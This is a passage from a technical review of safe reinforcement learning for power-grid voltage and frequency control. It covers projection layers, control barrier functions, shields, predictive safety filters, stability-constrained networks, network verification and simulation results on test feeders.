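Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values, such as A2C, the individual training updates are also identical. The arrangements differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, because many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action, which the paper calls action aliasing.

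On the feeder, proposals of $-0.3$, $0$ and $0.6$ are all projected to $-0.5$ and earn the same reward. If the projection is in the environment, a perfect critic would therefore assign the same value to every proposal above $-0.5$, and the policy would have no gradient to follow. Real critics make errors, which can create a slope that lets learning continue. If the projection is in the policy, the layer's derivative is exactly zero for all these proposals, regardless of the critic's accuracy. With several inverters, the policy can still learn how to share the absorption between them, because that part of the gradient remains, but more of the gradient is lost where several limits are active at once.

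The lost learning signal matters even though every applied action is safe. If the best setting were $-0.55$ and the policy proposed $-0.3$, small changes to the proposal would bring no benefit, so the policy might never reach $-0.55$.

When the correction is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract $w\|q_\pi-q\|^2$ from the reward, so that larger corrections reduce it more. This restores a direction for improvement but also changes the objective. When the correction is part of the policy, developers add a similar term to the training loss, which can push proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future corrections and can also move proposals into the interior.

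The tests compared the environment version and the policy version on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With TD3 and no remedy, the environment version was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, and some runs of the policy version failed to converge. With a remedy, the better of the two policy versions did at least as well on every task as the environment version with a penalty, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train. None of the tasks includes a power network, so the results help in choosing a training method but do not show how well voltages stay within limits. They support starting with the environment version, which is simpler and faster to train.

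### Control barrier functions

Projection onto next-step limits allows the grid to move right up to a limit in a single step. A control barrier function slows the approach. Let $h(x)\ge0$ describe the safe states of a system $\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input. The filter accepts only inputs that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ changes. Far from the limit the margin may shrink quickly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. The condition is linear in $u$, so finding the closest acceptable input is again a quadratic program.

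Kushwaha and Biron give a version for controllers that act in steps. In the sign convention used here, it is $h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)h(x_k)$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For example, with $h=1.05-v$ and $\eta=0.25$, a voltage of 1.03 may rise to at most 1.035 in the next step and 1.0388 in the one after. The margin after $k$ steps is at least $(1-\eta)^k$ times the initial margin, so it never becomes negative. With $\eta=1$, the condition is the same as one-step projection.

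When a limit is written as $h\ge0$, $h$ is a valid barrier function only if every safe state has an available input that satisfies the barrier condition. On the feeder, $h=1.05-v$ fails this test if solar injection can exceed 1.08, because the inverter then can't keep $v$ at or below 1.05. Kushwaha and Biron list infeasible programs and deadlock as open problems for barrier filters in reinforcement learning.

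Barriers are also difficult to apply to a full grid model because generator speeds change gradually, following differential equations, while bus voltages follow at once from the power balance. Many simplified models eliminate the voltages. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) keeps both the differential equations and the power balance, and computes how a voltage margin changes as the generators' states move while the power balance continues to hold. An operator's command may also act on a voltage only through a chain of controllers, so the method differentiates $h$ repeatedly until the command appears in the derivative.

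For inputs with fixed upper and lower bounds, the paper gives an exact test of whether any input satisfies a given constraint. For a constraint $a^\top u\ge b$, it amounts to checking

$$\sum_i \max(a_i\underline{u}_i,\ a_i\overline{u}_i)\ \ge\ b.$$

The inverter on the feeder must lower the voltage by 0.02. It can lower it by 0.024 if $X=0.04$, which passes the test, but by only 0.0192 if $X=0.032$, which fails. The test checks each constraint separately, so two constraints can both pass and still conflict, for example when one bus needs less reactive power and a neighbouring bus needs more.

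The guarantee assumes that the equations are smooth, that the power balance has a locally unique solution, and that disturbances and their rates of change stay within known bounds. It does not cover switching events or the moment when a device reaches a built-in limiter. Slack and the delay between control updates weaken the guarantee, so Albustami and colleagues calculate how far the certified region must extend beyond the original limits. They then compute offline a set that contains every state the filtered system could reach, and use it to certify safety under bounded forecast errors on two standard test grids, one with 39 buses.

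A filter may also have to work without a central computer. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, start from a quadratic program that keeps frequency within limits after a sudden imbalance between generation and demand. The rate at which frequency changes at one inverter depends on generators and loads across the network, so the ideal program needs a model of the whole system and data from all of it. In their local version, each inverter updates a single number using its own estimates of frequency and the rate at which frequency is changing.

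The local version has a weaker guarantee than the ideal program, which keeps frequency within the limits at all times in the model. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on how far the local version can take the system from the ideal path, and this also limits the size of any violation. The bound depends on how fast the filter responds, its starting point, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimates. They also analyse the extra deviation when an inverter has too little spare power to make the requested correction. If the bound is small enough to leave room, an operator can allow for it by setting the filter's limits further inside the real ones.

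### Simulate-and-reject shields

Projection needs a meaningful measure of distance between actions, which network switching lacks because opening one line can have completely different effects from opening the line next to it. A shield does not need such a measure, because it tests the proposed action directly. The test can use a full nonlinear simulation, since the shield only evaluates individual actions rather than optimising over all of them. A shield can also test a list of alternatives and apply the first that passes.

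On the feeder, a shield with a voltage threshold of 1.05 rejects $q=-0.3$. If the fallback is full absorption, the voltage falls to 1.046 at an operating cost of 0.0036, compared with 0.0025 for projection. A shield can therefore overcorrect, whereas projection makes the smallest change that meets the voltage limit.

The guarantee holds only if the fallback action is safe. Doing nothing is a common fallback, but it doesn't help when a failure elsewhere has already overloaded a line. Checking one step ahead also does not ensure that a safe action will exist at the step after.

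Model predictive shielding addresses the second weakness by also simulating a backup controller from the next state. The shield accepts a proposed action only if the backup could then bring the system to a known safe region. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested such a shield in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. It kept every episode safe on a simulated quadrotor but only 97.8% of episodes on a lane-keeping task, where the violations came from applying the method at discrete time steps.

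### Planning several steps ahead

A one-step correction can lead to a state from which no later correction works. For example, a battery added to the feeder can absorb up to 0.2 per step and has room for 0.3 in total. Solar injection is 1.0 for two steps and 1.2 for the next two, and the controller cannot reduce it. At 1.2, the voltage is still 1.056 even when the inverter absorbs as much as it can, so the battery must take 0.12 in each of the last two steps.

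Suppose the policy proposes charging 0.1 in each of the first two steps. One-step projection accepts both, because the inverter can keep the voltage within its limit. The battery then has room for only 0.1. The voltage is at least 1.051 in the third step and reaches 1.056 in the fourth.

A predictive safety filter plans over $N$ steps and changes the first action as little as possible. The program in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) has the form

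$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_0-u_\pi\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Here $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the sets of permitted states and inputs, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a terminal set in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. With a correct forecast and a four-step plan, the filter cuts the first charge from 0.1 to 0.06 and blocks the second, which leaves the 0.24 the battery needs later.

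A long plan without a terminal set can still fail. If the filter plans only three steps, it accepts the first charge of 0.1 because the remaining room of 0.2 is enough for the third step. One step later, the plan includes the fourth step. The battery now needs room for 0.24, so the program has no solution. A suitable terminal set would require enough room at the end of the plan for the rest of the peak.

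With a terminal set, the program is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. After the controller applies the first action of a plan, the remaining actions are still valid and end in $\mathcal{S}$. Adding one action from the known safe controller gives a full plan of $N$ steps, so the program has at least one solution at the next step, and likewise at each step after that. If the solver still finds no full plan, the 2018 method solves for a shorter horizon that ends when the last successful plan did, and then hands over to the safe controller. The controller could also use the stored plan if the solver runs out of time.

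The argument holds only if the system behaves as the model predicts. For uncertain models, the same paper tightens the limits on the planned states and inputs, and restricts the plan to regions where the model's error is small enough. Larger errors leave fewer allowed plans and can make the optimisation problem infeasible from the start.

Planning ahead is useful even without a complete proof. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) notes that a program with look-ahead is more likely to stay feasible than one-step projection, but leaves recursive feasibility for its learned model to future work. It adds that the standard way to prove recursive feasibility could make the method slower to compute.

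Even a recursively feasible filter doesn't make the closed loop stable. With no solar injection, the feeder's voltage stays between 0.996 and 1.044 for every inverter setting, so a policy could switch between full absorption and full injection at every step without the filter ever intervening. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability conditions to the program, with guarantees that range from bounded convergence to convergence to the target, and demonstrates the method on a driver-assistance task. Another approach is to build stability into the policy network.

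### Faster corrections and larger safe sets

A correction must also be computed in time. A small quadratic program is fast enough for inverters that Chen and colleagues update every six seconds. Training is more demanding, because the controller may need a correction at each of millions of steps. Ten million corrections take about 11 hours at 4 milliseconds each, or 1.4 hours at half a millisecond each.

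*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, 2026) replaces the solver with a trained network. An encoder maps a proposed action to a point in an abstract space, where training has arranged the permitted actions inside a ball. The method uses one simple formula to move any point outside the ball to its surface, and a decoder turns the result back into an action. It works even when the set of permitted actions is non-convex or disconnected, which makes ordinary projection difficult.

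On a test set made of two separate crescents, the basic version took about half a millisecond and produced a permitted answer in 84% to 97% of cases, depending on the objective. A version with two decoders reached 100%. An iterative correction method took 3 to 4 milliseconds and reached 98% to 99%. A network trained only with penalties was faster than either but produced a permitted answer in 41% to 91% of cases.

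These rates were measured on problems with at most ten variables, and Chzhen and Donti state that the method has no hard guarantee. In their reinforcement-learning tests, the encoder and decoder learned from 100,000 examples labelled only by whether an action caused an immediate violation, so a corrected action could still lead to a state from which a later violation was unavoidable. On one navigation task, the method averaged 24 violations per episode, compared with 54 for a Lagrangian method, but the average reward fell from 2.2 to −1.1.

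For linear grid limits, a designer could recover the one-step guarantee with little extra computation. The controller could compute the fast correction first, check whether the resulting action satisfies $v_0+Rp+Xq\le\overline{v}$, and call the exact solver only when the check fails. The check takes only a few multiplications.

Yun and colleagues keep the strict guarantee and address the difficulty of finding a safe set for a system with many state variables. Computing such a set on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so they certify only a small base set $\mathcal{B}$ around a resting point and train a backup policy to reach it. The larger safe set contains every state from which the backup policy reaches $\mathcal{B}$ within a time $T$ without breaking a limit on the way.

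At run time, the controller simulates the backup policy from the current state and derives linear constraints on the next action that keep a safe return possible. The backup policy's action always satisfies these constraints, so the optimisation problem always has a solution when the state is in the safe set. The backup policy needs no separate proof, because a badly trained one only makes the safe set smaller. A second policy learns the task, with the projection onto these constraints as its last layer.

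The safety theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained one. It requires a known deterministic model, a certified base set, an initial state inside the safe set and sufficiently fast control updates. In 10,000 simulated lane-keeping episodes, the method had no violations. Among the soft methods, a Lagrangian method kept 30% of episodes safe and CPO kept 64%. A policy with a high penalty also had no violations, but its typical tracking error was 1.11 m, compared with 0.53 m for the optimisation-based method.

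Yu and colleagues propose removing a shield after training. However, when Yun and colleagues removed the projection from their trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. Action aliasing may explain this, since a policy that trains through a projection gets little signal to make its own proposals safe. The policy Yu and colleagues have in mind is also penalised for each correction, so it may do better, but good behaviour behind a projection is no evidence that a policy is safe without it.

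Applying the method to a grid would require further work. Solar output and demand are uncertain, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics to future research. Size is a smaller obstacle. Their largest system has 10 state variables, while the simplified frequency model of Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese has 3n − 1 for n generators, or 29 for ten. The computation time for the most demanding part of the backup simulation grows with the cube of the number of states, so that part alone would take about 24 times as long.

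## Guarantees from network structure and from verifying a trained network

A designer can also obtain guarantees without solving an optimisation problem at run time. One way is to restrict the network's structure so that a property such as stability holds for any weights. Another is to train the network without that restriction and then prove how large its worst constraint violation can be.

### Slope limits for voltage controllers

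Most distribution networks lack real-time communication, so Cui, Li and Zhang let each inverter respond only to the voltage at its own bus. At every step the inverter updates its reactive power by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t - u(v_t-1),$$

where $u$ is a small neural network. The new setting changes the voltage, which changes the next setting, so a badly chosen $u$ can cause oscillations.

If $u$ is a straight line of slope $k$ on the one-bus feeder, each step multiplies the voltage's deviation from 1 p.u. by $1-0.04k$. The deviation shrinks only if $k$ is between 0 and 50. Without solar injection, the voltage starts at 1.02, and a slope of 25 brings it to 1.00 in one step. A slope of 60 overcorrects. Once the inverter reaches its limit, the voltage alternates between 0.996 and 1.006 indefinitely, so the controller is unstable even though the voltage stays within the 5% band.

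A controller can also be proven stable and still leave a voltage outside its band. With a solar injection of 1.2, the controller with slope 25 settles at full absorption, and the voltage stays constant but above the limit.

For several inverters, Cui, Li and Zhang prove that small deviations die out exponentially if each $u_i$ passes through zero and has a slope between 0 and $k_i$, where

$$\mathrm{diag}(k_1,\dots,k_N) \prec 2X^{-1}.$$

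The symbol $\prec$ means that the right side minus the left is a positive definite matrix. On the feeder, the condition reduces to $k<50$. Giving every inverter the same limit is simple but conservative. In the paper's example with two controlled buses, the common limit is about 2.0. Choosing the two limits to maximise their product gives 7.3 and 1.5, so one inverter may respond almost four times as steeply as under the common limit if the other responds slightly less steeply.

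The network meets the slope condition by construction. It consists of ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. For positive deviations $x$ it computes

$$u(x)=\sum_j s_j\max(0,\;x-b_j), \qquad 0=b_1\le b_2\le\dots,$$

and a second group of neurons handles negative deviations. The slope at $x$ is the sum of the weights $s_j$ whose thresholds $b_j$ lie below $x$. For example, weights of 10, 25 and −15 at thresholds of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 give slopes of 10, 35 and 20, all acceptable on the feeder.

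Ordinary training could make these sums negative. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, prevent this by training parameters $\mu_j$ instead of the weights $s_j$, and setting $s_1=\mu_1^2$ and $s_j=\mu_j^2-\mu_{j-1}^2$. The sum of the first $j$ weights is then $\mu_j^2$, which cannot be negative. An upper limit on the slope also requires a cap on $\mu_j^2$.

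Cui, Li and Zhang trained controllers with and without the restriction on a 33-bus test feeder. The unrestricted controller produced large, unstable oscillations, while the restricted one brought the voltages back towards nominal. Ordinary training can therefore produce an unstable controller, though this comparison does not show how often it does. The restricted networks also had a lower average cost than the best linear controller. The cost was 0.44 for the linear controller, 0.38 for networks with a common slope limit and 0.36 for networks with individually chosen limits.

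### Stability proofs for frequency controllers

These proofs typically use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and always decreasing while the system moves. Frequency control offers a physical example because the function resembles energy. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, study inverters that change their active power in response to the local frequency deviation $\omega_i$. The function adds the kinetic energy of the generators' deviations from their common final frequency $\omega^*$ to a potential energy that depends on the voltage angles between buses. Leaving out a small extra term that the full proof uses to establish exponential decay, this energy changes at the rate

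$$-\sum_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)\Big[D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)+u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\Big],$$

where $D_i$ is the damping that the grid already has. If $u_i$ increases with frequency, $u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)$ has the same sign as $\omega_i-\omega^*$, so the controller can only remove energy. Any increasing function through the origin therefore works, whatever weights training produces.

The proof covers all starting points at which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. Unlike the voltage result, it holds for any line parameters and network layout, provided that an equilibrium exists. It assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and a controller that acts continuously. An inverter that acts in discrete steps or with a delay could overcorrect if its response is very steep. In the paper's simulations, which use a more detailed generator model, training without the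 stability condition could produce unstable controllers, but the monotone ones remained stable.

A controller of this kind stops the frequency from drifting but generally leaves it above or below its nominal value. Jiang and colleagues add an integral term, which accumulates the deviation until the frequency returns to nominal, and make the power output an increasing function of that accumulated value. A Lyapunov proof again establishes stability for every set of weights. On a model of the 39-bus New England grid, they raised demand by 300 MW at each of three buses. The frequency returned to nominal, and its lowest point was higher than without the added control. They did not test an unrestricted network, so the experiment is evidence that the controller performs well, but not that the restriction is needed.

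### Controllers that communicate

Each bus sees only part of the grid's state, so the best reactive power for a given local voltage may differ from one hour to the next. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the monotone approach to inverters that exchange voltage measurements. Each inverter moves part of the way towards a learned target $\phi_i(v)$:

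$$q_i(t+1)=q_i(t)+\epsilon\big(\phi_i(v(t))-q_i(t)\big).$$

Earlier proofs required every target to decrease as the local voltage rises. The new condition applies only to the sum over all buses:

$$\big(\phi(v)-\phi(v')\big)^\top(v-v')\le 0 \quad\text{for all } v,v'.$$

One inverter may therefore respond in the "wrong" direction if the others compensate. To build such targets, the designer trains a network $g$, convex in the voltages, for each group of buses that can all communicate with one another, and sets $\phi$ to the sum of $-\nabla g$ over the groups. The negative gradient of a convex function always satisfies the condition.

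The Lyapunov function is $D=(v-v^*)^\top X^{-1}(v-v^*)$, where $v^*$ is the resting voltage. After one step it becomes

$$(1-\epsilon)^2D+2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\big(\phi(v)-\phi(v^*)\big)^\top(v-v^*)+\epsilon^2\big(\phi(v)-\phi(v^*)\big)^\top X\big(\phi(v)-\phi(v^*)\big).$$

The first term is smaller than $D$, and the condition makes the second zero or negative. The third can be large if the targets are steep, but it shrinks with $\epsilon^2$. The total is therefore below $D$ if

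$$\epsilon<\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{2}{1+L^2\|X\|^2}\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$. On the feeder, a target with slope −60 needs $\epsilon$ below about 0.30. A step of 0.25 shrinks the deviation from rest to 15% each time, while jumping straight to the target would multiply it by −2.4. Small steps thus allow steeper responses than a fixed slope limit does, but the controller may need more of them to settle.

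The proof uses the linear voltage model and assumes that active power stays constant while the voltage settles. It gives only local stability for the nonlinear equations. Yuan, Feng and colleagues also clip the targets to the inverters' limits, which their analysis of the convex networks doesn't cover. Clipping keeps a purely local target monotone, but it can break the collective condition by removing compensation that another bus needs.

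They tested the method on a 49-bus model of the University of California, San Diego microgrid with 13 controlled solar inverters. The networks learned by imitating optimal power flow (OPF) solutions, not by reinforcement learning. On a test day outside the training data, controllers without communication cut the combined cost of voltage deviations and losses by 67.5% compared with no control. Full communication raised this to 70.6%, closing less than a quarter of the gap to the OPF solution's 80.8%. Even fully connected controllers lacked measurements from the uncontrolled buses, and the monotonicity condition ruled out some useful responses.

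### Stable controllers that break limits

Simulations also show that a stable controller can violate voltage limits. In *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022) fitted monotone local controllers to OPF solutions on a 37-bus feeder with a band of 0.97 to 1.03 p.u. Their proof allows any step size below 0.369, and in simulation the controllers converged with a step of 0.1 but not with a step of 1. When the objective was only to reduce losses, the controllers' objective value was 4.9% higher than that of the OPF solution, compared with 30.7% higher for a standard linear rule. However, the lowest voltage under the learned controllers fell slightly below the band.

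This happened because many loss-minimising solutions lie exactly on a voltage limit, so a small imitation error can push the voltage past it. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues add that a local controller may settle outside the band even when another combination of inverter settings would satisfy every limit. To reduce the problem, they include artificial training points that set reactive power to its maximum whenever the voltage is outside the band. This helps inverters use all their capacity but does not guarantee that the capacity is sufficient or in the right place.

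Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, report a similar result for frequency. They train a network to imitate an optimal controller for wind turbines and include a Lyapunov condition in training. The condition bounds each activation function between two straight lines, which turns the stability requirement into a matrix inequality. The method works with ordinary multilayer networks, but not every set of weights satisfies the inequality. Training enforces the link between the network and the inequality only to a numerical tolerance, so a designer should recheck the inequality with the final weights.

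Some frequency trajectories in the simplified model still dipped slightly below the limit. The optimal controller uses as little wind power as possible, so it lets the frequency fall right to the limit and leaves no margin for imitation errors. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to absorb these errors. In a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid, the lowest frequency after a power imbalance of 0.75 MW was about 59.5 Hz with the neural network and 59.35 Hz without it, against a limit of 59.5 Hz. A linear controller trained without a stability condition kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge.

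### Mapping outputs into a safe set

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use network structure to guarantee the limits themselves. They model frequency control as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Ed_t,$$

where the state $x$ contains generator angles and frequencies, $u$ the power from controllable inverters and $d$ disturbances within known bounds. Before training, they compute a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states within the limits, together with a linear controller $Kx$ that keeps the system inside $\mathcal{S}$ whatever the disturbance does. At each step, the safe actions are

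$$\Omega(x)=\{u\in\mathcal{U}:\ Ax+Bu+Ed\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{ for every permitted } d\},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains the actions that the equipment can carry out. A network that always picks from $\Omega(x)$ never leaves $\mathcal{S}$.

It is easy to keep each network output $z_i$ between −1 and 1 but hard to confine the outputs directly to $\Omega(x)$, whose shape changes with the state. The gauge map solves this by stretching or shrinking the output vector along its own direction. Taking $Kx$ as the centre, let the safe deviations $w$ from it satisfy $F_i^\top w\le g_i$ for every $i$. The applied action is

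$$u=Kx+\frac{\max_i|z_i|}{\max_i\,(F_i^\top z/g_i)}\;z,$$

and $u=Kx$ if $z=0$. Suppose two inverters may each deviate by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the sum of their deviations may not exceed 0.15. The output $(0.5,\,1)$ gives the ratios 2.5, 5 and 10 for the three upper limits. Dividing by the largest gives deviations of 0.05 and 0.1, exactly on the boundary. Half that output gives half those deviations. The calculation needs only a few multiplications and a maximum.

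The gauge map also avoids the action aliasing of projection layers, because it sends each network output to a different safe action. For the feeder at full sun, the safe settings run from −0.6 to −0.5. With −0.55 as the centre, the map is $q=-0.55+0.05z$, so every change in the output $z$ changes the action.

Tabas and Zhang prove that the resulting policy is safe for any weights, that training can differentiate through it, and that it can approximate every policy that keeps the system in $\mathcal{S}$. The linear controller is one of those policies, so the best network performs at least as well. In simulations on a modified 9-bus grid, the learned policy had a lower cost than robust linear control, which has the same safety guarantee. It also outperformed a policy trained by the same algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, with penalties for violations. These comparisons come from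 one small grid, but the safety guarantee follows from the theorem.

The guarantee can make control overly cautious because it must hold for any disturbance within the bounds at every step. If solar injection on the feeder could jump from 0 to 1 before the next action, the inverter would have to absorb at least 0.5 even at dusk. If injection could reach 1.2, no safe set would exist, and the designer would learn this before deployment. The method also needs measurements of the whole state and a set $\mathcal{S}$, which is hard to compute for large grids. The guarantee covers errors in the linear model only if the designer includes them in the disturbance bounds.

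### Finding the worst case of a trained network

Verification searches for the largest violation a trained network can produce over a stated range of inputs. It covers the whole range, which testing can only sample, by writing the network as constraints in an optimisation problem.

The weighted sums between layers are already linear. A ReLU neuron $y=\max(0,z)$ has a kink, which the verifier represents with a binary variable $b$. If earlier bounds show that $z$ lies between $\ell<0$ and $h>0$, the neuron is equivalent to

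$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le hb,\quad y\le z-\ell(1-b),\quad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraints force $y=0$ and $z\le0$ when $b=0$, and $y=z$ and $z\ge0$ when $b=1$. The result is a mixed-integer program, which a solver can in principle solve exactly.

Suppose a trained policy for the feeder sets $q=-1.2\max(0,\,p-0.62)$, and the designer wants to verify it for solar injections from 0 to 1.08. The program maximises

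$$v=1.02+0.05p-0.048y, \qquad y=\max(0,\,p-0.62).$$

The highest voltage is 1.0510 with $b=0$, at $p=0.62$, and 1.0519 with $b=1$, at $p=1.08$. The policy's worst violation is therefore 0.0019 p.u. The solver also returns the input that causes this violation, which the designer can add to the training data.

Each undecided neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so 100 of them allow about $10^{30}$ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them, but large networks can still take too long. Bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer, is faster but may overestimate the violation. On the feeder, the crudest version uses only the fact that $y$ lies between 0 and 0.46. It then combines the highest $p$ with the lowest $y$, which cannot occur together, and gives a bound of 1.074. Replacing the neuron with the linear bound $y\ge p-0.62$ preserves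 the connection between $p$ and $y$ and gives 1.0519, which is exact here. In larger networks some overestimate usually remains, and verifiers reduce it by splitting selected neurons into their two cases.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied mixed-integer verification to neural networks that map demand to generator set-points. They used DC OPF, a linearised form of the problem that covers active power and line flows but not voltage magnitudes. On test grids of up to 300 buses, they bounded the largest constraint violation, distance from the optimal set-points and excess cost. The proven worst cases were up to ten times as large as those found by sampling, so a low violation rate on test data is weak evidence about the worst case. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the input range, and training on a wider range than the one to be verified reduced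 them.

The later *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) combines bound propagation with case splitting on graphics processors. The method checks all line limits in one problem instead of one at a time, and was in some cases more than 100 times as fast as a standard mixed-integer solver. These tests also used DC OPF. Voltage limits are harder to verify because the full power-flow equations add non-convex constraints to the binary ones.

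### From one step to a closed loop

Each OPF network in these studies makes one decision for one set of demands, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the inputs to the next. A proof for one step may therefore not rule out a violation that builds up over time, just as one-step projection let the feeder's battery fill up too early.

A verifier can cover several time steps by linking one copy of the network per step through a grid model, but each copy adds binary variables. A policy with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons needs up to 512 binary variables for one step and about 147,000 for a day of 288 steps. With bound propagation, overestimates can also accumulate from step to step. Any change to the weights, the grid's layout or the range of disturbances requires a new proof, whereas a monotone controller keeps its structural property through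 retraining.

One-step verification can prove safety over any number of steps if the designer finds a suitable set of states. Every state in the set must be within the limits, and the verifier must show that from each one the network's action keeps the next state in the set under every permitted disturbance. The same argument then applies at every later step, within the model. Finding a set that an already trained network preserves is difficult. Tabas and Zhang avoid that search by computing the set first and designing the network to keep the system inside it.

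## Simulation experiments on voltage limits

Researchers use simulations to measure what the proofs leave open: how often a trained policy breaks a voltage limit, by how much, and what it costs to prevent this. They usually run these simulations on public test feeders with historical load and solar data. Many also solve an OPF problem for the same days as a benchmark. They typically give the optimiser the whole day's data in advance, so a real-time controller will rarely match its results.

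### A layer built from the linear voltage model

*DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents DF-SRL, which places a projection after a TD3 policy. The test feeder is a residential low-voltage network with 18 nodes. At each node an aggregator, a company that controls customers' batteries, cars and solar panels, can add or remove up to 50 kW of active power. The controller acts every 15 minutes and must keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. while using as little of this flexible power as possible.

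The layer uses the DistFlow equations without the loss term, so the squared voltages $\hat v^2(\hat a)$ that it predicts are linear in the applied action $\hat a$. When the policy's proposal $a$ would break a limit, the layer solves

$$\min_{\hat a}\ \tfrac12\|\hat a-a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline v^2+\epsilon\ \le\ \hat v^2(\hat a)\ \le\ \overline v^2-\epsilon.$$

Hou and colleagues call $\epsilon$ a slack parameter, but unlike a slack variable, it tightens both voltage limits to allow for the linear model's error. The test feeder needs this margin because its main problem is low voltage in the afternoon and evening, and the linear model overestimates low voltages, so it can miss violations. The controller still violated the limits during training with $\epsilon=0.001$, but not with 0.002 or 0.005. Performance was about 5% better with 0.002 than with 0.005.

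To justify a margin of $\epsilon = 0.002$, Hou and colleagues measured the linear model's error over a year of data on feeders with 18, 34, 69 and 124 nodes. The largest error was 0.00188 p.u. However, $\epsilon$ applies to squared voltage, where 0.002 corresponds to only about 0.001 p.u. of voltage. If the errors are in voltage, as the paper labels them, the margin doesn't cover the largest ones. The clean test results would then mean that large errors did not coincide with voltages near a limit. Other feeders may need a much larger margin, as the one-bus feeder does under heavy load.

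Each algorithm had five training runs of 1,000 episodes. DF-SRL had no violations during training or on 30 unseen test days, and its cost differed from the optimiser's by 11.6%. Among the policies trained with a penalty, TD3 had the smallest cost gap, 35.9%, and averaged 14 violating steps. The others had gaps of 37% to 56% and averaged 12 to 23 violations. It is unclear whether these averages are for one day or the whole test, and 14 steps are 15% of a day but only 0.5% of 30 days.

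DF-SRL took 29 seconds to run a day of 96 decisions, compared with 15.7 seconds for TD3. The layer therefore adds about 0.14 seconds per decision, which is negligible for a controller that acts every 15 minutes.

The comparison is not entirely even, because all the penalty agents used the same weight of 400, with no reported search for a better one, and TD3 and DDPG used DF-SRL's training settings. An agent that uses more power and also breaks more limits has learned badly rather than traded one aim for the other, and better tuning might improve its results on both.

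The task also suits projection unusually well. Without voltage limits, the cheapest action is to use no flexible power. If a policy always proposed zero, the layer would make the smallest possible correction, measured by the sum of squares. The problem as formulated also has no energy limits that link one step to the next. Hou and colleagues did not include this policy among their baselines, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed.

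### Layers that learn the voltage model

Many owners of batteries and solar panels don't have access to the network's line data. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) replaces the physical model in the layer with a linear regression that predicts all bus voltages from loads and actions. The test feeder had 33 buses and five buildings, each with 150 kW of solar panels, a 25 kWh battery and some load it could reduce. One agent per building learned to sell flexibility to the electricity market. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes on two years of data.

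In a one-week test, the agents with the layer had no violations and earned 12% less than an optimiser with perfect information. The same algorithm with a penalty had one violation and earned 15% less than the optimiser. A multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common training method, had three violations and earned 16% less than the optimiser. One violation in a week is too few to show that the layer caused the difference.

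The penalty was also very weak, at €1 per p.u. of excess. A voltage 0.01 p.u. outside its band for one step cost a cent or two, while discharging one of the 5 kW batteries for an hour at €0.10 per kWh earned 50 cents. The formula as printed is weaker still, because it sums signed distances from the limit over the whole test horizon before discarding negative totals, so hours well inside the band can cancel an excess. Mylonas and colleagues report zero violation cost throughout training with the layer, but they calculate it with this formula. Their algorithm also adds exploration noise after the projection, so the layer could not have guaranteed safe training.

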